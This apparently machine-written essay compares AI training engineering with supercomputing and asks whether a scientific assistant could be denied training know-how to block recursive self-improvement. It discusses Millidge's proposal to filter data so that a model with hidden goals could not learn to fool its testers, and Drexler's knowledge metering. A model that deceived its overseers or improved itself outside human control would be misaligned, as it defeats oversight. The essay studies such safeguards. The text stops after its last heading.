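# Is the engineering of large-scale AI training ordinary supercomputing knowledge, and could a scientific AI be denied it?

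## What a training run and a supercomputer simulation have in common

High-performance computing (HPC) means running one computation across many tightly linked processors. Weather forecasters, oceanographers and engineers who study fluid flow have worked this way for decades. Training a large AI model is also one computation spread over many processors. A program adjusts billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Zhang (2025) teaches the subject from an HPC perspective in *Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, a lecture at Rutgers University. One example in the lecture is OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, which took 1,024 processors two months to train.

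The training stack is all the software that turns a cluster of machines into a working training run, from the network drivers to the training script. Whether building it takes different skills from ordinary high-performance computing (HPC) matters to anyone who wants a scientific assistant, an AI that helps only with scientific or engineering computing. If the skills are the same, nobody can remove one from the assistant and keep the other.

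### The machine and its messages

Training runs and supercomputer simulations both use clusters of computers, called nodes, each with its own memory and joined by a network called the interconnect. Nodes for AI training have graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and simulations increasingly use them too. *Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning* (Ben-Nun and Hoefler, 2018) lists three measures of an interconnect: latency (the delay before a message arrives), bandwidth (the volume of data per second) and message rate. Data generally moves more slowly between nodes than within one, so programmers in both fields try to keep data close to the processor that uses it.

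A process on one node cannot simply read another node's memory, so processes on different nodes exchange messages. In scientific computing they usually do so through the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard that the MPI Forum maintains. MPI covers, among much else, point-to-point messages, which go from one process to another, and collectives, which are communication operations involving a whole group of processes. The most important collective for training is the all-reduce, which sums an array across processors and gives each the total.

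### One step of a simulation

To simulate the flow of air over a wing, a programmer covers the region with a mesh of cells and stores the pressure and velocity in each. A rule derived from the physical equations, called a stencil, computes each cell's next values from its present values and those of its neighbours. To run in parallel, the program divides the mesh into blocks and assigns one to each process. Cells at the edge of a block have neighbours in other blocks, so each process also stores copies of the outermost cells of the adjoining blocks, called ghost cells.

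*Persistent and Partitioned MPI for Stencil Communication* (Collom, Burmark and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle. Each process updates its own cells and then performs a halo exchange: it packs the new edge values into a contiguous block of memory, sends them to its neighbours, waits for theirs to arrive and unpacks them into its ghost cells. Then the next step begins. On a two-dimensional mesh, a process has up to eight neighbours. It sends its right edge to the process on the right, its bottom edge to the process below, and the corner cell to the process diagonally across. In three dimensions, it has up to 26 neighbours.

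The method works because each process receives far less data than it computes. Collom and colleagues timed exchanges for a mesh of 2,048 cells on each side, on up to 4,096 processes. At 4,096 processes, dividing the mesh into equal cubes would give each process 128 × 128 × 128 cells, about 2.1 million, surrounded by roughly 100,000 ghost cells. Each process would therefore receive fewer than 5 values for every 100 it computed. As the number of processes grows, the blocks shrink and have more surface relative to their volume, so the exchange comes to dominate the running time at large scale.

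The method depends on sending only what the neighbours use. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026) describes four implementations of the halo exchange in a GPU version of an ocean and sea-ice model. The most wasteful is an all-gather, in which each device receives every other device's entire block. In the paper's illustrative case, a device used 30 of the 1,138 values it received.

### One step of training

Svedas, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training*, divide a training step into four stages. In the forward pass the model takes a batch of examples and computes a prediction for each. A loss function then condenses the errors into one number. The backward pass works from the output back through the layers, by the chain rule of calculus, and yields the gradient, which gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter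 grew. Finally the optimizer moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

w(k+1) = w(k) − α ∇L(w(k)),

where w(k) is the list of parameters at step k, L is the loss on the current batch, ∇L is its gradient and α, the learning rate, sets the length of the move. Training a large language model takes hundreds of thousands of such steps.

This simple optimizer carries only the parameters from one step to the next. Adam, a widely used alternative, also stores two running averages for each parameter, one of its past gradients and one of their squares. It uses them to adapt the size of the move to each parameter. A model with 175 billion parameters therefore needs 350 billion extra numbers, which the training program must hold in memory, update at every step and save along with the model.

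Engineers divide the work in three main ways, often all at once. In data parallelism, each group of processors holds a copy of the model, works on different data, and averages gradients with the others, so every copy makes the same update. In tensor parallelism, several processors divide the matrix multiplications inside a layer and combine their partial results. In pipeline parallelism, successive layers sit on different processors, and small batches pass through them in turn.

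### How far the likeness goes

In both a training run and a supercomputer simulation, each process repeatedly computes on the data it holds, exchanges results with other processes and updates its state. In the research Ben-Nun and Hoefler surveyed, MPI became the usual means of communication from 2016 onward, as the field recognized that deep learning has much in common with large HPC applications. They write that machine-learning researchers had "rediscovered" several summation algorithms. Simulation developers now borrow from AI training too. *IB-Flows* (2026), a code that simulates fluids pushing on solid structures, performs part of its halo exchange with NCCL, the Nvidia GPU collectives library on which much AI training relies.

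Training and simulation differ in the pattern of messages between processors. A cell's update depends on the cells beside it, whereas a parameter's update depends on every example in the batch, whichever processor handled it. A stencil therefore needs only a few messages to neighbours, while data parallelism needs a sum over all the copies of the model. *Tools-CC-Bench* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two fields' communication patterns as markedly different. It reports that tensor and pipeline parallelism often move only tens of megabytes at a time but can do so thousands of times per training step, while data parallelism moves up to tens of gigabytes a few times per step. It puts typical transfers in scientific computing at hundreds of megabytes to tens of gigabytes.

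That last range fits collectives better than it fits simulation as a whole. The halo messages in Collom and colleagues' benchmarks ran from about 6 kilobytes to 4 megabytes. Both fields therefore have large and small transfers, and an engineer who moves from simulation to training meets operations they already know, but in different proportions. This matters in practice because the best algorithm for a collective depends on the size of the message and the number of processors. But choosing an algorithm by message size is itself a standard HPC skill, so it is hard to see this as a separate body of knowledge.

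### Why anyone would withhold this knowledge

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the present-day form of the argument as a potential feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and the research produces more capable AI. When this loop runs without human intervention, it is often called recursive self-improvement. The institute worries that AI could then advance faster than people can measure its abilities, assess the risks and test safeguards.

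AI systems already do part of the work of building new AI systems. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems using the training stack to run experiments under human direction. A scientific assistant without the knowledge to do this work is appealing because an AI that cannot build AI systems cannot improve itself, however good it becomes at chemistry or aerodynamics.

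The argument is sound, but it covers less than it first seems to. An assistant that cannot run a training cluster might still propose a better model design for someone else to train. A user might also give it the missing knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, kept text on biological threats out of their models' training data and found that the models could still use such information when the prompt contained it. The loop could also run through several systems. A 2019 report by Eric Drexler for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, described recursive improvement as spread across many automated research services, in contrast to the older picture of one agent that rewrites itself. In that case, an assistant that speeds up somebody else's training code contributes to the loop without changing its own code. Withholding the knowledge can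 at most prevent one system from doing this part of the job using what it has learned.

### Removing the text

The researcher Beren Millidge made the best-known proposal of this kind in a blog post, *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023). Millidge had a different concern, a model with goals of its own that behaves well only while people are testing it. To succeed, such a model would have to know that it is an AI in training, how the training algorithm works, how deployment differs from training, and what its overseers look for. Most of that information comes from documents, so Millidge proposed leaving those documents out of the training data. The crude version would drop the main discussion forums for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and the machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv. Millidge guessed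 that these hold about 80 percent of the relevant material.

Millidge considered four objections in the post. The first was that some laboratories plan to use AI for alignment research, and a model that has never seen the field would be a poor helper. Millidge proposed training the model without the material, checking that it is safe, and only then teaching it the field under close watch. The second was that machine-learning papers may improve general reasoning, as computer code seems to, so removing them would weaken the model overall. Millidge doubted this, more confidently for the forums than for the papers, and was willing to accept the loss if it occurred. The third was that good training text is scarce. Millidge replied that the material is a tiny fraction of the total and that developers already discard text for legal reasons. The fourth was that a very capable model could infer whatever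 the filter missed. Millidge conceded that this may be true but thought it unlikely that filtering would have little or no effect.

In the comments on a forum copy titled *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, one reader called removing whole sites too broad and crude. The reader suggested having a language model search for a few narrow topics instead, such as how developers will test AIs for deception. Millidge agreed that the filter could be much more targeted.

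Millidge ran no experiment, and later tests of data filtering covered other subjects, namely biological threats (O'Brien and colleagues) and medicine (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). A filter with a different purpose also has to catch different material. A model needs to know about tests for deception to fool its overseers, but not to run a training cluster. For that it needs the manuals of communication libraries and the source code of training programs, much of which lies outside the forums and papers on Millidge's list. Some documents cover both supercomputing and machine learning. Ben-Nun and Hoefler's survey explains all-reduce algorithms that any HPC programmer would want to know, and a few pages later explains how batch size affects learning.

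### Separating knowledge from the ability to learn

Eight years before Millidge proposed removing documents from a broad training set, Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed starting with a learner that has almost no knowledge and adding only what its task requires.

Drexler's proposal assumes an AI that can already improve other AI systems by rewriting them. Its operators choose how to measure improvement. Rewarding higher scores would produce a smarter system, but Drexler suggested rewarding brevity (minimum description length, or MDL) to find the shortest system that, after suitable teaching, still passes broad tests of learning. This would remove stored facts such as vocabulary, which is bulky and easy to teach again later. The operators would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one specialty from a controlled supply of information. Drexler called this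 practice knowledge metering. The operators could restart a specialist from a saved copy before each task so that it accumulated nothing from its work, and could compress it again into a system that no longer learns.

Drexler's worked example, in an appendix on engineering design, is close to a scientific assistant. One specialist discusses requirements with the user, others propose designs, others evaluate them using a simulation server, and a curator files the good ones in a catalogue for later use. Drexler acknowledged that safe specialists might form an unsafe system when combined, and that it is sometimes very hard to judge what a system could infer from the knowledge it has.

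The scheme is awkward as a way to prevent self-improvement, because the compact learner must, by design, keep its capacity for recursive improvement. Drexler also expected it to keep, at least implicitly, the formal sciences, in which he included mathematics, statistics and computer science. He reasoned that nobody can deduce contingent knowledge, such as the words of Chinese or the mass of the electron, from general principles, so omitting it and controlling later inputs keeps it out. But a good enough learner can work out omitted knowledge again if it follows from general principles.

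### Three questions for each task

Training engineering contains knowledge of both kinds, and three questions help to sort it. One is whether the method existed in supercomputing before it was used in AI training. If it did, the textbooks and code that a scientific assistant learns from already contain it, and removing it would damage the skill the assistant is meant to provide.

A method that is new to training may still be easy to derive, so it also matters whether someone who knows the supercomputing version could work out the training version from a description of the model. For example, an HPC programmer who learns that several copies of a model must average their gradients after every batch does not need a machine-learning paper to think of an all-reduce. A filter can remove the paper, but any assistant with the same background could still make the inference.

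Judging the result of a training run requires knowing how models learn. When a team spreads a simulation over twice as many processes, the equations stay the same, so the team can check the code by comparing the answer with the earlier run's, which it should match apart from rounding. Doubling the number of model copies in a data-parallel run, while keeping each one equally busy, also doubles the batch, and this changes the optimization itself. Ben-Nun and Hoefler report that the quality of the trained model falls once batches exceed a certain size, and that adjusting the learning rate raises this limit without removing it. A programmer could therefore get every message right, keep the processors fully occupied and still produce a worse model. Researchers could not have predicted the limit from the theory of message passing; they found it by training models and looking at the results. Such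 knowledge is contingent in Drexler's sense, which makes it the more promising thing to withhold.

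## Dividing a model among processors

Engineers divide a large model first of all because it does not fit on one GPU. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted the bytes for a common arrangement, in which the GPU does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers while the Adam optimizer works in 32 bits. Each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy of the weight, and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages.

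A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 70 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes, or 1.12 terabytes. Holding that state alone takes 12 GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory each (1,120 / 96 ≈ 11.7).

The program must also keep the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, because the backward pass uses them to compute gradients. Their size grows with the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the batch. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a batch of 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens, Rajbhandari and colleagues report that the activations take 60 gigabytes, compared with 24 for the model's state. A program can save memory by discarding most activations and computing them again during the backward pass. In this example, that cut the 60 gigabytes to about 8 but required roughly a third more computation. Simulation codes that run their equations backwards to find sensitivities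 have long used the same technique.

### Sharding the model's state

In plain data parallelism, every GPU holds all 16 bytes for every parameter. ZeRO removes the repetition by sharding some part of the state, so each GPU stores only its share of that part. For the 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, the savings are as follows.

| What the program shards | Bytes per parameter on each GPU | Memory per GPU |
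|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Master copy and Adam averages | 4 + 12/64 | 293 GB |
| The same, plus gradients | 2 + 14/64 | 155 GB |
| The same, plus weights | 16/64 | 17.5 GB |

Only the last version fits, and PyTorch, the most widely used training library, offers it as fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Just before a layer runs, the GPUs assemble its full weights with an all-gather. They compute the layer, discard the weights they gathered, and gather them again for the backward pass. A reduce-scatter then sums the gradients and leaves each GPU with only the portion it stores.

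An all-reduce of the gradients moves as much data as one reduce-scatter plus one all-gather. Full sharding uses one reduce-scatter and two all-gathers, so it moves 50 percent more. That figure assumes one all-gather for the forward pass and one for the backward pass in each training step. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the program splits its batch into several microbatches that run in turn, it repeats the all-gathers for each one.

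An HPC programmer would learn little here. A simulation never copies its whole mesh to every process, so storing each value once is the normal starting point. The all-gather is the unusual part. It was wasteful in the previous section's ocean model, where a device used few of the values it received, but in training a GPU uses every weight it gathers. Anyone who knows that each copy of the model applies all its weights to its own data can work this out.

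### Splitting a matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, and many of these matrices come in pairs. Let X be the activations, with one row per token. The layer computes

Z = f(XA)B,

where A and B are weight matrices and f is a simple function that acts on each number separately. The usual form of tensor parallelism, which Nvidia introduced in its Megatron-LM software, cuts A by columns and B by rows. With two GPUs, both hold X. The first has the left half of A and the top half of B, and the second has the other halves. Each GPU multiplies X by its half of A, applies f, and multiplies the result by its half of B. Each now has a matrix of the full size of Z that contains half of every sum, and an all-reduce adds the two.

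Cutting by columns first lets each GPU apply f without exchanging data with the others. If A were cut by rows, each GPU would hold partial sums after the first multiplication, and the GPUs would have to add them before applying f, since f(a + b) does not generally equal f(a) + f(b).

The traffic can be estimated easily from the size of an activation array, which *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives as sequences × tokens per sequence × width × bytes per number. One sequence of 8,192 tokens in a model of width 8,192, at 2 bytes per number, makes 134 megabytes. With p GPUs, each moves about 2(p − 1)/p times that amount in one all-reduce. Adding GPUs therefore reduces each GPU's arithmetic but hardly changes its traffic, and the next layer cannot start until the exchange ends. So engineers keep tensor parallelism inside an NVLink domain, a group of GPUs joined by Nvidia's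 fastest links, which has 8 GPUs in many machines and 72 in some newer ones.

Between these regions, each GPU can save memory by keeping the activations of only some of the tokens, a refinement that Nvidia calls sequence parallelism. The program then replaces the all-reduce with an all-gather before each region and a reduce-scatter after it.

Supercomputing had more efficient ways to multiply matrices long before. *Tesseract* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) traces them to an algorithm that Cannon published in 1969. It arranges p processors in a square grid of side q = √p and gives each a block of both matrices. The blocks in row i of the first matrix move i places left, and those in column j of the second move j places up, so that every processor holds two blocks that must be multiplied together. Each processor multiplies its pair, adds the product to its running total, passes the first matrix's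 block left and the second's up, and repeats this q times. SUMMA, a later algorithm, uses the same grid but replaces the shifts with broadcasts along rows and columns. The 2.5D method of 2011 stacks d such grids and uses extra memory for copies of the data to reduce communication.

| Method, for n × n matrices | Arrangement | Memory per processor | Data moved per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Line | n² | n² |
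| Cannon | Square grid | n²/p | n²/√p |
| 2.5D | d stacked grids | dn²/p | n²/√(dp) |
| 3D (d = p^(1/3)) | Cube | n²/p^(2/3) | n²/p^(2/3) |

The table leaves out constant factors. At 64 processors, the last column falls from n² to n²/8 for Cannon's algorithm and n²/16 for the cube.

Machine-learning researchers openly adopted these methods. In *Maximizing Parallelism in Distributed Training for Huge Neural Networks*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2021) arranged GPUs in a cube. They gathered the activations along one axis and the weights along another, multiplied them, and summed the results along the third. On 64 GPUs, their version ran 2.32 times as fast as the one-dimensional split and 1.57 times as fast as a two-dimensional one. Wang and colleagues adapted SUMMA and the 2.5D method together, and their version ran 1.38 times as fast as the one-dimensional split when they added GPUs to a fixed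 problem.

The textbook algorithms must be adapted for training. A textbook algorithm computes one product of two matrices and treats both matrices alike. A training layer needs three products, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and its output must be stored where the next layer expects its input. Bian and colleagues found that their output was laid out in a different orientation from the input, so they swapped two of the axes after each layer. The weights also persist from step to step, while the activations are new each time and grow with the batch. A competent numerical programmer could make these adjustments from a description of the layer.

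Nvidia's current software still uses the one-dimensional split, but in small groups and together with sharding. Fan and colleagues show that for a matrix multiplication, data parallelism, tensor parallelism and FSDP are all cases of one scheme. The program cuts the weights t ways and the tokens c ways, and may store either input in smaller pieces and gather it before use. This is close to the pattern of gathers and sums in the cube. They also derive the value of t that minimizes communication time when the program shards both inputs:

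t* = √(1.2 × (h′/s) × (B_t/B_c)),

where h′ is the width between the two matrices, s the number of tokens per GPU, and B_t and B_c the bandwidths available to the two kinds of exchange. For h′ = 32,768 and equal bandwidths, 8,192 tokens per GPU gives a t* of about 2, and 512 tokens gives about 9. The formula ignores any communication that the program hides behind computation. Everything in it comes from matrix sizes and link speeds, which is how HPC programmers have always reasoned about such choices.

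### Splitting a long sequence

Context parallelism cuts each sequence into pieces and gives each GPU one piece, much as a simulation divides its mesh into blocks. The matrix multiplications are easier to divide than a mesh because they process each token independently, so the GPUs don't need to exchange data at the edges of their pieces.

The likeness ends at attention, the operation by which a language model relates tokens to each other. Each token produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens and uses the results to weight an average of their values. *HyDra* (2026) explains that because attention couples all tokens, the GPUs must either pass blocks of keys and values round a ring or regroup the data with an all-to-all exchange, in which every GPU sends different data to every other. If a sequence is split into 128 pieces,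 the GPU that holds the last piece needs keys and values from the other 127, whereas a block of mesh cells needs data only from a thin layer of neighbouring cells.

Fan and colleagues measured the effect on a model with 2 trillion parameters. They lengthened the sequences from 8,000 tokens to a million while keeping 512 GPUs and 4 million tokens per step, or 8,000 per GPU. The time per step rose from 5.1 to 35.8 seconds, as attention grew from 3 to 64 percent of GPU activity. A mesh code with a fixed number of cells per process would take roughly constant time. At a million tokens, almost none of the communication between pieces of a sequence overlapped with computation.

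Dividing a model among processors has closer precedents in scientific computing than mesh calculations. Astronomers who compute the gravitational pull of every star on every other pass blocks of stars around a ring of processors, and parallel Fourier transforms regroup their data with an all-to-all exchange. An assistant that knew only stencil calculations on a mesh would be misled by the analogy, but one with a broad scientific education would have a better one.

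### Sending tokens to experts

Many large models are now mixtures of experts. A layer in such a model has many smaller blocks of weights, called experts, instead of one large block. A small learned component called the router sends each token to a few of the experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them. Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs. One all-to-all exchange sends each token to its experts, and a second returns the results.

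*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, estimates that each GPU sends about T × K × h × (E − 1)/E numbers in one exchange, for T local tokens, K experts per token, width h and E GPUs. With 4,096 tokens, 8 experts per token, a width of 7,168 and 64 GPUs, each GPU sends about 231 million numbers and gets as many back in every mixture-of-experts layer. These figures are averages. GPUs that hold popular experts receive more, and the other GPUs have to wait for them to finish.

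Particle simulations have much the same problem. Particles drift from one processor's region to another's and crowd together in some places, which results in an uneven all-to-all whose message sizes are known only at run time. The programmer can only move the boundaries between regions, because physics determines where the particles go. Engineers training a model can change where tokens go, usually by adding a term to the loss that rewards an even spread. They may also cap the number of tokens an expert accepts and drop the rest, whereas dropping particles from a simulation would violate conservation of mass.

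This freedom allows a failure with no equivalent in physics. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes routers that lower the balancing term while the actual imbalance grows, which it calls token gerrymandering. The evidence is a worked example and a single training run, so it is unclear how often this happens. Any engineer who counts tokens per expert would see the imbalance, but finding the cause requires looking at what the loss rewards, which a message-passing textbook does not cover.

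Experts also weaken the case for full sharding. With FSDP, traffic grows with the total number of parameters, while useful arithmetic grows with the much smaller number each token uses. Tao and colleagues saw throughput fall as they added experts, although the work per token hardly changed. They dropped FSDP and now keep each GPU's experts in place for the whole step. Fan and colleagues kept the gathers but started them early enough to overlap most of them with computation. Tao's team had 8 GPUs per NVLink domain and Fan's had 72, so neither result shows that the other team chose badly.

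### Choosing the degrees

The degree of a form of parallelism is the number of ways it divides its object. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* recommends settling the degrees in a fixed order:

1. List the layouts that fit in memory, including activations.
2. Among these, take the smallest tensor, pipeline, expert and context degrees that still fit, and give the remaining GPUs to data parallelism.
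3. Keep tensor and expert groups inside an NVLink domain. To grow beyond it, add pipeline stages, which exchange much less data. For the experts themselves, prefer expert to tensor parallelism, because cutting small matrices makes them slow to multiply.
4. Add context parallelism for sequences of about 8,000 tokens or more. Below 4,000 it usually costs more than it saves.
5. Profile the run, fix the largest bottleneck, and return to the first step, since a fix often frees or consumes memory.

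A bad choice usually shows in the profile.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits only if the program recomputes every activation | Too little memory | Lower-precision numbers; optimizer state in the host's memory |
| Collectives take much of the step | Heavy traffic on slow links | A different placement of groups; overlap with computation |
| Gaps between kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU) | The host launches work too slowly | Lower tensor degree; larger microbatches |
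| Busy GPUs with low utilization | Matrices too small | Several experts' multiplications in one kernel |
| Some pipeline stages wait for others | Uneven stages | A different division of the layers |

Unbalanced stages can waste a lot of time. In one of Fan and colleagues' pipelines, the final stage had 20 percent more computation than the average, and the first stage spent 29 percent of each step on transfers and waiting. With balanced stages, the unavoidable idle time would have been 4.5 percent.

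The best layout depends on the machine as much as on the model. For DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia's engineers used 4 pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism on 256 GB200 GPUs. They used 8 pipeline stages and a tensor-parallel degree of 2 on 1,024 older H100s, which each have less than half the memory. Both layouts spread the experts across groups of 64 GPUs. A group that size fits inside one NVLink domain on the GB200 machine but spans eight nodes on the H100 machine.

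Estimates made in advance can also be wrong. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers chose 16 pipeline stages, an expert-parallel degree of 8 and no tensor parallelism. Throughput fell short of their estimates, and they went from 1,024 to 1,536 GPUs to stay on schedule. HPC teams also choose a process grid from a memory budget and a map of the network, then measure and revise, so somebody who has tuned a climate model would only need to learn the names of the options.

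### When a larger batch stops helping

The advice to give spare GPUs to data parallelism has a limit that profiling doesn't reveal, because the batch grows with the number of model copies. Fan and colleagues trained their 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs, with one sequence of about 8,000 tokens per GPU, and each GPU ran at 98 percent of its speed on 4,096 GPUs. That is superb scaling by HPC standards, but the batch was about 100 million tokens, and the speed measurement doesn't show whether the model learns as much from each token as it would with a smaller batch.

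The gradient of a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training data. In a small batch the estimate is noisy, and adding examples reduces the noise. Once the noise is small compared with the gradient, more examples improve the estimate only slightly and would be more useful in a later step. Researchers call the batch size where this begins the critical batch size. With a suitably adjusted learning rate, increasing the batch up to this size leaves the loss after a given number of tokens about the same, but increasing it further makes the loss worse.

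Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They started several branches with different batch sizes from saved copies of two OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, taken at different points in training. They trained each branch on 2 billion tokens and looked for the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of that of the smaller ones. This critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. Model size made little difference. An older shortcut, which estimates the limit from the variance of the gradients, gave values that were too low by several orders of magnitude. They then trained the smaller model with a batch that grew during the run, and reached a slightly better loss in 43 percent fewer steps.

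Engineers use fitted formulas to plan the batch size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the critical batch size at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens, subtracts 20 percent for safety and rounds down to a power of two. For a run on 100 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.4 million tokens, which the safety margin reduces to 2.7 million and the rounding to 2.1 million, or 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens. A team with 4,096 GPUs could then give a whole sequence to at most 512 copies of the model. To use them all, it would have to spread each copy over 8 GPUs, even if the copy fit on one. Rajbhandari and colleagues had already given this limit in 2019 as a reason to keep splitting models after sharding had solved the memory problem.

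The formulas disagree with each other. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, looked for the best batch size, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, and modelled the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, M the batch size in tokens, K the number of steps, and the other letters are constants fitted to training runs. The data set fixes the product M × K, so a larger batch means fewer steps. The best batch then grows as D^0.57, whatever the size of the model. Earlier studies that Schaipp lists have exponents from 0.38 to 0.69. One of them took nearly a million GPU hours of training runs, though Schaipp recovered almost the same law from 28 percent of the runs.

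The limit also depends on the training method. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that a 72-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss with Muon, a newer optimizer, than with a variant of Adam, although the Muon run used twice the batch size. Repeating the training data lowers the best batch size. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on the same billion tokens and found the lowest loss at 64 sequences per batch, or about 0.26 million tokens. Formulas from single-pass training had predicted three to five times as much. Under the same deadline, a small batch on fewer GPUs could beat a large batch on more GPUs.

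The fastest layout in turn depends on the batch size. In *COPUS*, Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) found that tensor and pipeline parallelism are faster for small batches and data parallelism is faster for large ones. Their system multiplies measured speed by estimated progress per example, and changes both batch size and layout during the run. It reached its target loss 4 to 8 percent sooner on average than the best fixed alternative, so an engineer who ignores the connection loses a little time.

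The closest analogue in simulation is an iterative solver that needs more iterations when the programmer divides the mesh into more pieces. The programmer can measure how far the solver's solution is from satisfying its equations, but engineers can judge a training run only by comparing it with other runs.

Withholding the limit on batch size offers weak protection, even though it is the kind of contingent knowledge that seemed most promising to withhold. A user could type the result of a million GPU hours into a prompt in one line. Merrill and colleagues' procedure is also an ordinary parameter sweep, and each branch used a third of one percent of the data planned for the full run. An assistant that had never read about critical batch sizes could find the limit the same way if it had some reason to suspect that one existed.

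## Scheduling communication so that processors do not wait

However engineers divide a model, the processors must exchange data in every training step, and a processor sits idle while it waits for the data it needs. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports that in five training jobs on one company's production clusters, using 384 to 1,664 GPUs, communication took up to 20 percent of each step in the best case and up to 55 percent in the worst. Newer hardware tends to make the problem worse. Between Nvidia's A100 GPU of 2020 and its B200 of 2024, arithmetic became 7.2 times as fast, but links within a node became only 3 times as fast and links between nodes only twice as fast, according to *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* by Sul, Lim and colleagues.

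### The cost of an all-reduce

Data parallelism needs an all-reduce of the gradients in every step. The obvious method is to send all the gradients to one processor, which adds them and sends back the total. With p processors and N bytes of gradients on each, that processor must receive (p − 1)N bytes and send the same amount, so its link becomes a bottleneck.

A ring all-reduce spreads the traffic evenly. Each processor cuts its array into p pieces and exchanges data only with its two neighbours on a ring. In the first round it sends one piece to the right, receives a different piece from the left, and adds that to its own copy. In the next round it passes on the sum it has just formed. After p − 1 rounds, which together are called a reduce-scatter, each processor holds one piece of the complete total. The processors then pass the finished pieces round the ring for another p − 1 rounds,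 called an all-gather, until every processor has them all.

Each round takes the latency a plus the time to send N/p bytes at bandwidth B. The 2(p − 1) rounds together take

T = 2(p − 1)a + 2((p − 1)/p)N/B.

Thakur, Rabenseifner and Gropp's *Optimization of Collective Communication Operations in MPICH* derives the same cost with a further term for the additions. Patarasuk and Yuan's *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations* proves that no algorithm can send less data if the processors do all the adding. Summing a single number across p processors takes at least 2(p − 1) messages, because each additional processor requires at least two more. That averages 2(p − 1)/p messages per processor, which is the factor in the formula.

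A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of gradients at 2 bytes each. On 64 GPUs with links of 25 GB/s, the second term is 2 × (63/64) × 140/25, or about 11 seconds. The first term, with a latency of 10 microseconds, is about a thousandth of a second. If engineers also split each copy of the model over four GPUs, each GPU averages only its own 35 GB with its counterparts in the other copies, and the exchange takes about 2.8 seconds. A training step may contain only a few seconds of computation. If it contains 5 seconds, GPUs that compute first and communicate afterwards would be waiting for 69 percent of the time without the split and 36 percent with it.

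Adding processors hardly changes the second term, which never exceeds 2N/B, but the first term grows in proportion to p. For short messages, Thakur and colleagues therefore used recursive doubling, in which processors exchange whole arrays with partners 1, 2, 4 and more places away. On 64 processors this takes 6 rounds instead of 126. They measured where each algorithm was fastest and built the thresholds into MPICH, a widely used version of MPI. Simulation programs already depended on fast sums. In a five-year study of a Cray supercomputer in Stuttgart, reduce and all-reduce had accounted for more than 40 percent of the time programs spent in MPI functions.

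### How the ring reached deep learning

Patarasuk and Yuan published their ring algorithm in 2009, but many deep-learning programs of the following years used parameter servers, machines that collect gradients from the others and average them. Sergeev and Del Balso (2018) report in *Horovod* that engineers at Uber lost about half the capacity of 128 GPUs using parameter servers. A single server became a bottleneck, and several servers could saturate the network.

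In 2017 Baidu released the ring as a small C library and as a patch for TensorFlow, then a leading training library. Baidu described the method as well known in HPC "but underused in deep learning" (insideHPC, *Baidu Releases Fast Allreduce Library for Deep Learning*, 2017). It had achieved a 31-fold speedup in training a network on 40 GPUs. Uber's engineers built Horovod from Baidu's draft, replacing its ring with the one in Nvidia's NCCL library. To use Horovod, a user added a few lines to a single-GPU program and started it with the ordinary MPI launch command. Two image models reached 88 percent of ideal scaling with Horovod.

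Scientists have since learned the method from training libraries. *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026), a paper on modelling underground reservoirs, gives the ring's traffic formula while explaining how its neural network was trained on several GPUs. A filter that removes machine-learning papers by subject could easily keep this one.

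### Overlapping the exchange with the backward pass

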